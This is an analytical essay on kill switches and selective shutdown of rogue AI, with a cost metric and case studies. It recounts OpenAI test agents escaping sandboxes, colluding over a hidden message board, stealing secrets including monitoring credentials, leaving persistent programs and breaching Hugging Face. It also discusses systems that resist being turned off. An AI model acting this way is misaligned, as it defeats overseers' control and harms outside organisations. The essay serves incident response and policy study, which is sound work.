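# Can a misaligned AI be stopped without shutting down the systems it runs on?

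## What would it mean to stop an AI that shares its infrastructure with everyone else?

An AI kill switch is a mechanism, prepared in advance, for quickly halting an AI system. The name comes from factories, where a red button cuts the power to one machine. But AI systems usually run on data centre chips, networks and power lines that banks, hospitals and governments also use, so a crude shutdown may stop those services too. Selective shutdown means stopping the AI while the other services keep running.

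In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists several bills on emergency shutdown that members of the US Congress had introduced by late September.

### What runs when an AI runs

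A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. The file does nothing until an operator loads the weights into the memory of AI accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations large models need, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). The operator can run many copies of the model from the same weights. Anyone else who obtains the file and has enough accelerators can do the same, so the model can run on machines its developer doesn't own.

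A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools by software called a harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions such as running code or using a website. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. He says a harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code. A minimal one can be that short, but commercial harnesses are much longer.

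The accelerators sit in data centres, next to ordinary servers and storage. Many of these buildings belong to cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, so one customer's AI agent may share a building, a network and sometimes a physical machine with another customer's payroll system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five "survival dependencies", the things an AI needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Only an AI that operates at global scale needs all five. People could intervene at any of them, but each also serves purposes other than AI.

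### Misaligned, rogue, out of control

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Most known examples are mundane. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI acting outside human control, whether or not it is conscious or malicious.

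The coin example comes from an assessment by more than 100 experts, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report defines loss of control as scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary keeps an older, looser wording, "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording suits shared infrastructure better because it includes cost, and much of the cost of regaining control there would fall on people who have nothing to do with the AI. The experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, but their evidence predates December 2025 and therefore the July incident.

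Gruetzemacher builds on the same distinction between cases where regaining control is impossible and cases where it is extremely costly. In the first case, no response plan helps, and only earlier preparation could have helped. In the second, he divides the response into containment, which keeps the AI from spreading or acting further but may not remove it, and neutralisation, which removes it so that it does not return when people lift the restrictions.

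The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that standard, a developer could lose control of a model that harms nobody. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most definitions concern control of the AI and neglect control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. This objection is especially relevant to shutdowns, because a government that cut the power to a region might regain control of the AI there but lose reliable hospital care.

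### Four meanings of "off"

In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, defines a kill switch narrowly as the ability to interrupt an AI agent's action. Whoever deployed the agent can do this by denying it computing power, but that ends only one copy. Other copies started from the same weights keep running, and the harness may too. Nguyen points out that it can switch to another company's model.

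Withdrawing a model goes further. The developer stops serving it to anyone and ends every running copy on machines the developer controls. The weights stay on disk, so the developer can reverse the decision. Every customer loses the service at once, including those whose copies were doing nothing wrong.

A developer can permanently delete only the copies of the weights it can reach. Deleting its own copy achieves almost nothing for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such models "cannot be recalled once released". The same problem arises if someone steals the weights or the AI copies them elsewhere.

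The last meaning is halting a process that other people and programs now carry on, and the button metaphor fits this one worst. If an agent sends a payment instruction to a bank's system and somebody then stops the agent, the instruction may still go through, so killing the agent's own program may not be enough. Gulf News uses this hypothetical case to distinguish stopping an activity from checking its effects. It cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

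Several critics think the phrase "kill switch" oversimplifies the problem. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS told the news agency AFP, NDTV's source, that the image of a single button is misleading because no one person controls AI as a whole. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that AI services run across many data centres in different countries, with thousands of machines and backup systems designed to save work during an outage. These are good objections to a switch for all AI, but they are weaker against a switch for one system on machines that somebody owns. AFP also noted that whoever controls what a specific system depends on can shut it down.

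Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, argues in The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) that companies describe their models in human terms, as though they escape or lie, when any harm comes from how people built and deployed them. He blames the July incident on a badly engineered test environment. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University likewise told AFP that talk of kill switches can encourage the idea that machines have a will of their own and distract from growing dependence on these systems. McGraw seems right about who is responsible, but that doesn't make the system easy to stop, since an agent that got out through bad engineering is as hard to find as one that got out any other way.

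### When an off switch works

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three conditions that the "just switch it off" argument takes for granted. Someone must identify the danger in time, be able to trace it to components they can reach, and be able to interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. All three conditions often hold, and Sienicki and Sienicki call shutdown a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure. But the argument fails if any one of the conditions is not met.

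*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of a question from officials at the British foreign ministry, examines how a system comes to fail the three conditions. Earlier discussion focused on motive, arguing that a system with almost any continuing task has a reason to resist being turned off because it does better at the task if it keeps running. The essay instead looks at mechanics. It lists six properties that make a thing hard to unplug, most of which also belong to things with no motives. The six fit fairly well under the three conditions.

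Two of them prevent timely detection. With rapidity, the system's power or impact grows faster than people can react, even if they are able to shut it down. With imperceptibility, people either don't notice the growth or notice it without realizing that it leads to harm. Imperceptibility is more likely with today's neural networks because researchers cannot yet determine a model's goals from its weights. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a partial answer to both problems, an automatic limit that can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the underlying cause.

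Robustness and expansionism both affect how far a shutdown has to reach. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious design flaw and plan for someone pulling the power supply from some of their machines. Anyone trying to stop a system built this way has to find and deal with every point where it runs. An expansionist system replicates and grows, as computer viruses and invasive species do. The usual remedy for those is to remove the resources that feed the spread or wait for the resources to run out.

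Intervening against an AI is more dangerous when other things depend on it or when it is defended. If valuable things depend on the AI, it becomes "too big to fail", and people who would lose from its removal have reason to oppose removing it. An organisation may therefore still have the legal authority and physical access to switch the AI off but be unable to use either, because it has no workable alternative to the AI. Defences include anything that could deter or punish an attempted shutdown, such as cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection.

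The essay claims that enough of any one property can make a system very hard to unplug. That looks too strong for robustness. A web service spread over twenty data centres will survive a power cut at any of them, yet its owner can usually take it down with a few commands, because the software that starts the copies can also stop them. Robustness protects a system against outsiders and accidents, but it protects against the owner only when the owner has lost that management software or never had it. Dependence is more worrying in the near term, and the essay also expected the first real obstacles to come from collateral damage and people's emotional attachment to AI systems. Developers have commercial reasons to make their products fast, reliable and indispensable, so three of the six properties can appear without any misbehaviour by the AI.

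### Measuring selectivity

To compare ways of stopping a rogue AI, let *R* be the share of its running copies that a measure stops, and *L* the share of legitimate service that the measure takes down. A perfectly selective shutdown has *R* = 1 and *L* = 0.

Killing a single process disrupts almost no legitimate service, so *L* is close to zero. If the rogue AI has only one copy, this stops it and *R* is 1. If it has a thousand copies, *R* is 0.001.

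Closing a data centre stops every copy of the AI in the building. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a kill switch at this scale "could be trivially easy", a matter of cutting the power or the internet connection. *R* is then the share of copies that were in the building, and *L* is whatever the other tenants were running there and can't move to backup sites.

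An internet shutdown brings *L* close to 1 for anything that needs the network, but it does not guarantee that *R* will also be close to 1. Nguyen disagrees, arguing that shutting down the whole internet is the only way to guarantee success. A harness that calls a distant model would stop working, but a machine that holds both the weights and the accelerators would keep computing for as long as it had electricity. The shutdown would contain that machine by cutting it off from everything outside its local network, but the machine could resume its outside activity when the connection came back.

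*R* can make a measure look more effective than it is. If a measure stops 900 of 1,000 copies, but the remaining 100 can find spare machines and double their number each day, there will be more than 1,000 copies again on the fourth day. Nobody can calculate *R* without knowing how many copies there were to begin with. Unless services are weighted, *L* counts an hour without intensive-care monitoring the same as an hour without video streaming, though losing the monitoring is more harmful.

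The two numbers also don't determine whether a shutdown is worth the damage it would do. An executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that halting a company's systems to stop one badly behaved agent would do more damage than the agent. He is surely right about that agent. But the same *L* might be worth accepting to stop an AI that was spreading and doing serious harm, which is why the third condition requires a comparison of hazards rather than a harmless shutdown.

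### Three cases

The difficulty of stopping an AI depends mostly on where its copies are and who relies on them. In the easiest case, the AI runs only on its developer's machines and no outside service needs it. The developer can count the copies and reach them all, and *R* = 1 with *L* near zero is a realistic aim. NDTV reports that Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, considers emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" in a similar case, a centralised system wholly under its operator's control.

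In the second case, the developer can reach the copies, but other people's services depend on them. Withdrawing the model would bring *R* to 1, but the problem is *L*. Papernot expects cutting off computing power to become a worse kill switch as institutions automate more of their work, because it would also stop their legitimate functions, at a cost he calls "enormous".

In the third case, the AI has copied itself onto machines its developer does not control, which puts *R* in doubt. Papernot imagines AI spreading a worm, a program that replicates from computer to computer. Stopping it would mean interrupting every copy at the same time, "device by device by device", and each device would have an owner who uses it for something else.

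The second and third cases can also occur together. If a widely used model had copied itself elsewhere, withdrawing the official version would cut off its customers and leave the outside copies running.

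## Can an AI be stopped while it is still on its developer's machines?

If an AI runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can usually stop it without anyone outside the company noticing. The AI depends on a running task, permission to enter other systems, a network connection, the servers that run the model, and the weights. The developer controls all of these and can take each away separately. A narrower measure disturbs fewer people but leaves more running, so it makes sense to start with the narrowest one that is likely to work.

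### From one session to the weights

The most limited way to stop an AI is to end a single task or session. The operator kills the harness, so the agent can take no further steps. Only the person who set the task loses anything, usually some unfinished work. Other agents keep running, as does anything the stopped agent has already started elsewhere. The operator has to stop the agent from outside because it could ignore a message telling it to stop. Homeland Security News Wire warns in *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* that such an instruction does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

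The operator can revoke the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let it into other systems. The agent keeps running and can still use anything that doesn't require a login. Some services also accept a token until it expires, so the agent may keep its access for a while after the token is revoked. Revoking a credential also cuts off anyone else who uses it. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, many of the company's research jobs shared one credential for the internal server that supplied them with software packages. Revoking it would have cut off all of those jobs, including the ones doing nothing wrong.

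Revoking credentials also fails against an agent that can make new ones. In July some of OpenAI's agents obtained the key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens. Deleting one token would have achieved little until OpenAI replaced the key.

Blocking outgoing traffic contains the agent but leaves it running, so it can still work on or damage whatever it can reach inside the block. Every other job behind the block also loses its connection, which matters to researchers who need to download data or install software. The block has to cover indirect routes too. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet connection in July, and the company concluded that this restriction is insufficient when agents can reach shared services that do have one.

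Stopping the servers that run the model ends every copy on them, whatever each copy was doing. If an agent's harness runs elsewhere, the harness gets no more answers from that model but might be able to call a different one. Everyone using those servers loses access to the model. The owner can stop the servers with its ordinary management software, without special controls inside the chips.

An operator can often avoid most of that disruption by disconnecting only the suspect agents from the model, which then keeps serving everyone else. This is much easier if the agents and the model run on separate systems, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

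Locking the weights prevents new copies from starting. The operator moves the files into restricted storage, removes the working copies and changes the encryption keys. This doesn't affect a copy that is already running, because its weights are in the accelerators' memory, so the operator also has to stop the servers. Nobody can use the model until the operator lifts the lock. The operator usually has to lock more than one file, because training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints. Developers train some of those further into derivative models, which may behave in the same unwanted way.

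A business that uses another company's model has only some of these controls. It can end the task, revoke the agent's credentials, block traffic on its own network and cut its own connection to the model. The provider has the servers and the weights, so a kill switch that the business buys can stop the business's own agents but can't withdraw the model they use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are experimenting with layered kill switches, which detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. Such a switch should normally be enough to stop one agent misbehaving in one company's accounts department, and using it doesn't affect the provider's other customers.

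### Work that carries on after the agent has stopped

A payment instruction that has reached a bank can go through after the agent that sent it has stopped, and a recurring job can continue for much longer. If an agent has scheduled a nightly job on a cloud service, the service will keep running it until somebody finds it and cancels it there.

OpenAI trains its frontier models to launch a small number of subagents and divide a task among them. If the harness runs the subagents as separate processes, an operator who ends only the original agent's process may leave the subagents working.

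In the July incident, for example, OpenAI's agents left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Ending the session of the agent that wrote the program would not have removed it, and another agent could have kept sending it commands. In a separate case, an agent replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's package server with one of its own, so any job that later requested the file could have received the substitute, even long after the agent was gone. OpenAI found no evidence that any job received it.

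The NCSC issued interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents. It advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Since stopping the AI process may not be enough, the NCSC also recommends restricting the agent's network access, so that it can't send more instructions to outside systems, and cutting its connection to the model, so that any harness still running can't get its next steps from the model.

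Neither control cancels a job that an outside system has already accepted. To cancel it, responders need to know what the agent handed over and to whom. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of human users, and only the permissions its task requires. Responders can then search for everything created under that identity. The NCSC also recommends that organisations keep transcripts of what agents did, along with access and network logs, and make those logs tamper-proof where they can. Credentials should expire quickly, which limits how long a forgotten job can keep using them.

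Under the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network access, the agent has no external connection and the model runs locally. The agent can't pass work to outside systems unless it first breaks out. There is no remote model to disconnect, so the operator would have to stop the local machine, but that is a minor drawback for high-risk tests. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are around to intervene. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this provisional advice.

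Homeland Security News Wire proposes that organisations test their ability to stop agents with a "stand-down drill". Testers order several agents that are working together to stop, then check that they have lost access to other systems and are no longer doing anything. Testing the agents singly can miss what they do as a group. The drill is sensible and takes few resources, and it is particularly worth running before an agent gets access to anything important. However, it will mostly find remaining access or activity in the places where testers think to look. They might not think to check something like the package server that OpenAI's agents had been using to communicate, which nobody had set up for that purpose.

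### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI had to use almost all of these controls in July 2026. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents ran on an internal research model, which drove most of the later activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers. OpenAI meant each agent to work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but some reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find material that would help them with the test.

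Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13, according to a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's account of the investigation.

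All 700 agents were running as part of OpenAI's own evaluations, so OpenAI could stop them all by stopping the evaluations, without having to find each one. Ending one agent's session would have stopped only about 0.14% of the participants and left its messages on the board for the others.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several such signs.

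A partial stop followed on July 5. The agents had generated so much traffic that the package server went down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server early on July 6. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and shortly after midnight on July 8 agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had repaired the server and removed the shared credential from new jobs, but it had gone back to running agents on the same kind of task. Some of the agents that built the next message board came from a model whose training had overlapped with the first one. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered.

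Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but had not identified the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

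The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, about eleven and a half days after the agents had reached the internet. It concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI did not know that its agents were probably responsible until about nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face's production systems. It made its role public on July 21.

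Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on July 19, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, and gained full control of an underlying machine. Three minutes before the stop began, an agent solved the problem the test had set.

### What OpenAI switched off, and who lost service

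OpenAI widened the shutdown over the following ten days. In the first hours of July 20, responders ended six jobs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages. That day they blocked ExploitGym from running at all. They first blocked all outgoing traffic from jobs in the affected research environment, then removed the package server from that environment. They wiped and reinstalled machines known to be compromised and started to rebuild the whole cluster.

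By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every job using the research model's family and locked the weights. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, a low-traffic one that the earlier sweep had missed. Even on machines it owned, OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to shut down the last copy it identified. Reaching *R* = 1, where every copy has stopped, requires a complete list of the copies as well as the ability to shut them down.

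OpenAI says that the incident did not affect customers' data or the functions and availability of its products. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible given what was switched off, since only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of selectivity, because customers were using it while OpenAI was ending test runs of the same model. OpenAI could stop the test copies separately because they ran in a research environment under their own job type. *L*, the share of legitimate service lost, was therefore close to zero for the public, but OpenAI's own researchers lost evaluations, network access, a package server and a model.

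The shutdown did little for Hugging Face, however, because the breach of its systems had ended on July 13, six days before OpenAI began stopping anything, and Hugging Face had contained it from its own side. On July 19, OpenAI's responders interrupted a further round of activity against OpenAI. The incident is good evidence that a developer can stop hundreds of agents without interrupting its customers' service, but it gives little reason to expect that the developer will do this before the agents harm somebody else. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, drew a similar lesson from the recent incidents, saying that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

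The methods were ones that security teams ordinarily use against human intruders, such as ending jobs, deleting accounts, blocking traffic and rebuilding machines. Locking the weights mostly means controlling access to files. On June 27 the responders had already traced the suspicious activity to a particular evaluation, and OpenAI would have lost some test results if they had stopped that evaluation. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders lacked the means to stop it, but they judged that they didn't need to.

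The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had a smaller incident on July 28. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI ended all evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within one hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. This suggests that an hour is achievable, though AISI's operation was much smaller than OpenAI's, and its staff had good reason to be alert because OpenAI had gone public only a week earlier. Ending the runs could not by itself withdraw the proposed code change, which was on GitHub, outside AISI's test machines.

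### Pausing by default

OpenAI has since changed what its responders should do when they are unsure. Previously, somebody had to make the case for stopping an activity. Its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company now expects them to pause the activity.

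Such a rule rests on comparing the expected harm of ignoring an alert with the cost of a pause. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *H* the harm if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of a pause. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*. For illustration, if a pause wastes $10,000 of computing and staff time, and a missed escape would do $10 million of damage, responders should pause whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.1%. *C* is very low for an internal evaluation, because staff can run it again. The same rule would be much harder to follow for a model that hospitals were using.

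On the July 19 timeline, a pause under the new rule, 30 minutes after the alert, would have come at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company made this assessment already knowing what to look for. The pause rule seems more important than the monitoring change, because the June alert arrived two weeks before the breach and people decided to let the run continue.

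OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or test, so that responders don't have to assemble a list during an emergency. Another planned system would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not respond quickly. The stated goal, quoted by Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation makes sense for internal tests, where five hours was far too long and a mistaken shutdown does little harm. Monitoring remains imperfect. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

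### The September pause

OpenAI stopped much more of its work in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It ended the affected training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Ending the run had already stopped that agent. The pause was a precaution against other agents finding the same gap or a similar one, and it halted a lot of work in which nothing had gone wrong.

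OpenAI ended that pause on October 1, after 11 days, as The Tribune reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed internal use of its frontier models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's own account from October 23, describes offline environments for training and testing.

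OpenAI used part of the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. The company fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted. A pause can therefore both contain an agent and give the operator time to fix the weaknesses that let it escape. In July, OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations only two days after finding the compromised package server.

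Outsiders can't yet say how well the repairs work. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the weaknesses from their pilot review that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' activity since the July incident and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found these cases in retrospect, so much of the activity probably wasn't stopped at the time.

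Few AI services could stop for 11 days as easily. OpenAI paused its own research, so the disruption fell mostly on the company itself, and it could decide when the delay was worth it.

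## What is lost when a model that others depend on is switched off?

A developer whose customers rely on a model has the same controls that OpenAI used on its own research, but deciding to use them is harder, even if the model doesn't resist. Hospitals, firms and public bodies have built the model into their work, and some of that work stops when the model is switched off.

As Nicolas Papernot warned in an AFP article carried by NDTV, cutting off computing power becomes a worse kill switch as institutions automate more tasks. Each added task raises *L*, the share of legitimate service lost, but doesn't change *R*, the share of rogue copies stopped. The argument assumes that institutions can't quickly go back to another way of doing the work. Where they can, the only loss comes from the changeover.

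### Convenience and danger

A shutdown is dangerous when somebody would get hurt before a fallback, meaning a simpler system or a manual procedure, is working. A marketing department could go without its writing assistant almost indefinitely without anyone getting hurt, but a hospital ward that uses a model to watch for patients who are getting worse may have only a few minutes to get a fallback working.

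The available figures mostly measure adoption. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already used AI. Almost a quarter reported using AI agents at least moderately, though the share among all companies is lower. Only one in five had what they considered a mature way of governing agents that act on their own. Jackson adds that governments, including that of the United States, are rapidly adopting AI for work ranging from administration to national defence.

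*This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more than 300,000 business customers. Anthropic has also announced partnerships with two IT services companies, TCS and DXC, to build Claude into products and systems for banks, airlines, healthcare and the public sector. This information doesn't distinguish a hospital that drafts letters with a model from one that relies on it to notice a heart attack, so it can't show how often *F* exceeds *T*. It does suggest that AI is moving into places where *T* is short.

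### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. On the same day it gave a small number of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

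The government's order to withdraw the two models did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor and complied under protest. Nobody had accused Fable 5 of acting on its own, so the case is useful evidence about withdrawing a popular model but has little bearing on whether a withdrawal would stop a rogue AI.

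Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients that these included Claude Opus 4.8 and advised companies to review how far they had integrated such models and what they needed for business continuity. Competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also unaffected. Anthropic's two accounts don't include figures for how many customers switched or what the suspension cost them.

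Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a limited group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, about 18 days after Anthropic switched it off.

European executives took the suspension as a warning. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the US could cut off access to these systems. In CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Nadia Kadhim of the research non-profit Aithos worried about what could happen to hospitals, energy providers and banks, but did not claim that any had stopped working.

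These worries are reasonable for a cutoff of all American models, since Europe has few credible substitutes. But the June suspension was a mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, which is hardly long enough to rebuild an essential process around it, and customers still had access to whatever they had been using on June 8.

Spending data from after the suspension also suggest that most work could run on other models. According to a Ukrainian news report from Channel 24, *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, the payments company Ramp analysed transactions by 70,000 US businesses and found that Fable 5 had levelled off at 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools. Businesses kept Fable 5 for their hardest tasks and, to save money, gave routine work to cheaper models, including older ones from Anthropic and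 open models from China. A task that accounts for little spending can still be critical, but customers who have already moved routine work to several models will find it easier to lose one of them.

### Two outages as yardsticks

Two failures of ordinary digital services give a better idea of what could be lost. On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike hit 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*), but many belonged to large organisations. The cyber insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion (Axios, 2024, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*). It affected every Fortune 500 airline and roughly three-quarters of the top healthcare organisations and banks.

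Healthcare lost $1.94 billion, more than any other industry, and worldwide losses may have reached $15 billion, according to Parametrix figures in Neowin. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that more than 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online by July 24, five days after the update.

In October 2025 a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, failed for about 14 and a half hours. Two automated programs that manage network addresses interfered with each other and left DynamoDB, one of AWS's main databases, without a working address in the Northern Virginia region. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. According to Actuarial Review, the risk analytics firm CyberCube estimated that the failure affected more than 70,000 organisations.

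Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike is roughly eight to eleven times its estimate for AWS, though the two cover different groups of companies. The gap is less clear in CyberCube's estimates of what insurers would pay, because the ranges overlap. They are $400 million to $1.5 billion for CrowdStrike (Fortune, 2024) and $38 million to $581 million for AWS.

Withdrawing an AI model would be more like the AWS outage, because the customers' own computers would keep working and the provider could restore the service centrally. But AWS engineers were trying to restore the service quickly, whereas a developer that has withdrawn a misbehaving model has to keep it off until somebody is satisfied that it is safe. Losses at the AWS rate for 18 days would total $15 billion to $19 billion. This estimate is crude, because customers would find substitutes for some services within days, while other losses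 would grow as unfinished work piled up.

Turning a service back on can also take longer than fixing it. AWS repaired the original fault in a little over two and a half hours but needed about twelve more to recover fully, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The system that manages its physical servers had lost contact with them and tried to reconnect to a huge number at once. It fell so far behind that its attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively. A developer restoring a popular AI model could face a similar rush and would do better to readmit customers gradually.

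### One hospital group, three kinds of shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in late July 2026, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI system at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro. Throttling means limiting how much work a system accepts. A provider could also move customers to an older model. The choice between these measures matters a good deal to users.

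Suppose a hospital group sends one model 10,000 requests a day: 2,000 for triage notes, 3,000 for scheduling, and 5,000 for billing. Nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care, and the model writes up their decisions in the triage notes. A nurse needs four extra minutes to write a note by hand. The current model makes a mistake in 2% of notes, and an older model makes one in 4%.

| Task | Throttle to 40%, triage first | Older model | Full stop, no fallback prepared |
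|---|---|---|---|
| Triage notes | All 2,000 completed | All completed, with 80 faulty notes a day instead of 40 | Nurses write all 2,000, taking about 133 extra hours a day |
| Scheduling | 2,000 of 3,000 completed; clerks do the rest | All completed, probably with more mistakes | Clerks make every change by phone |
| Billing | Bills go out late | All completed, probably with more mistakes | Bills stop until staff can prepare them |

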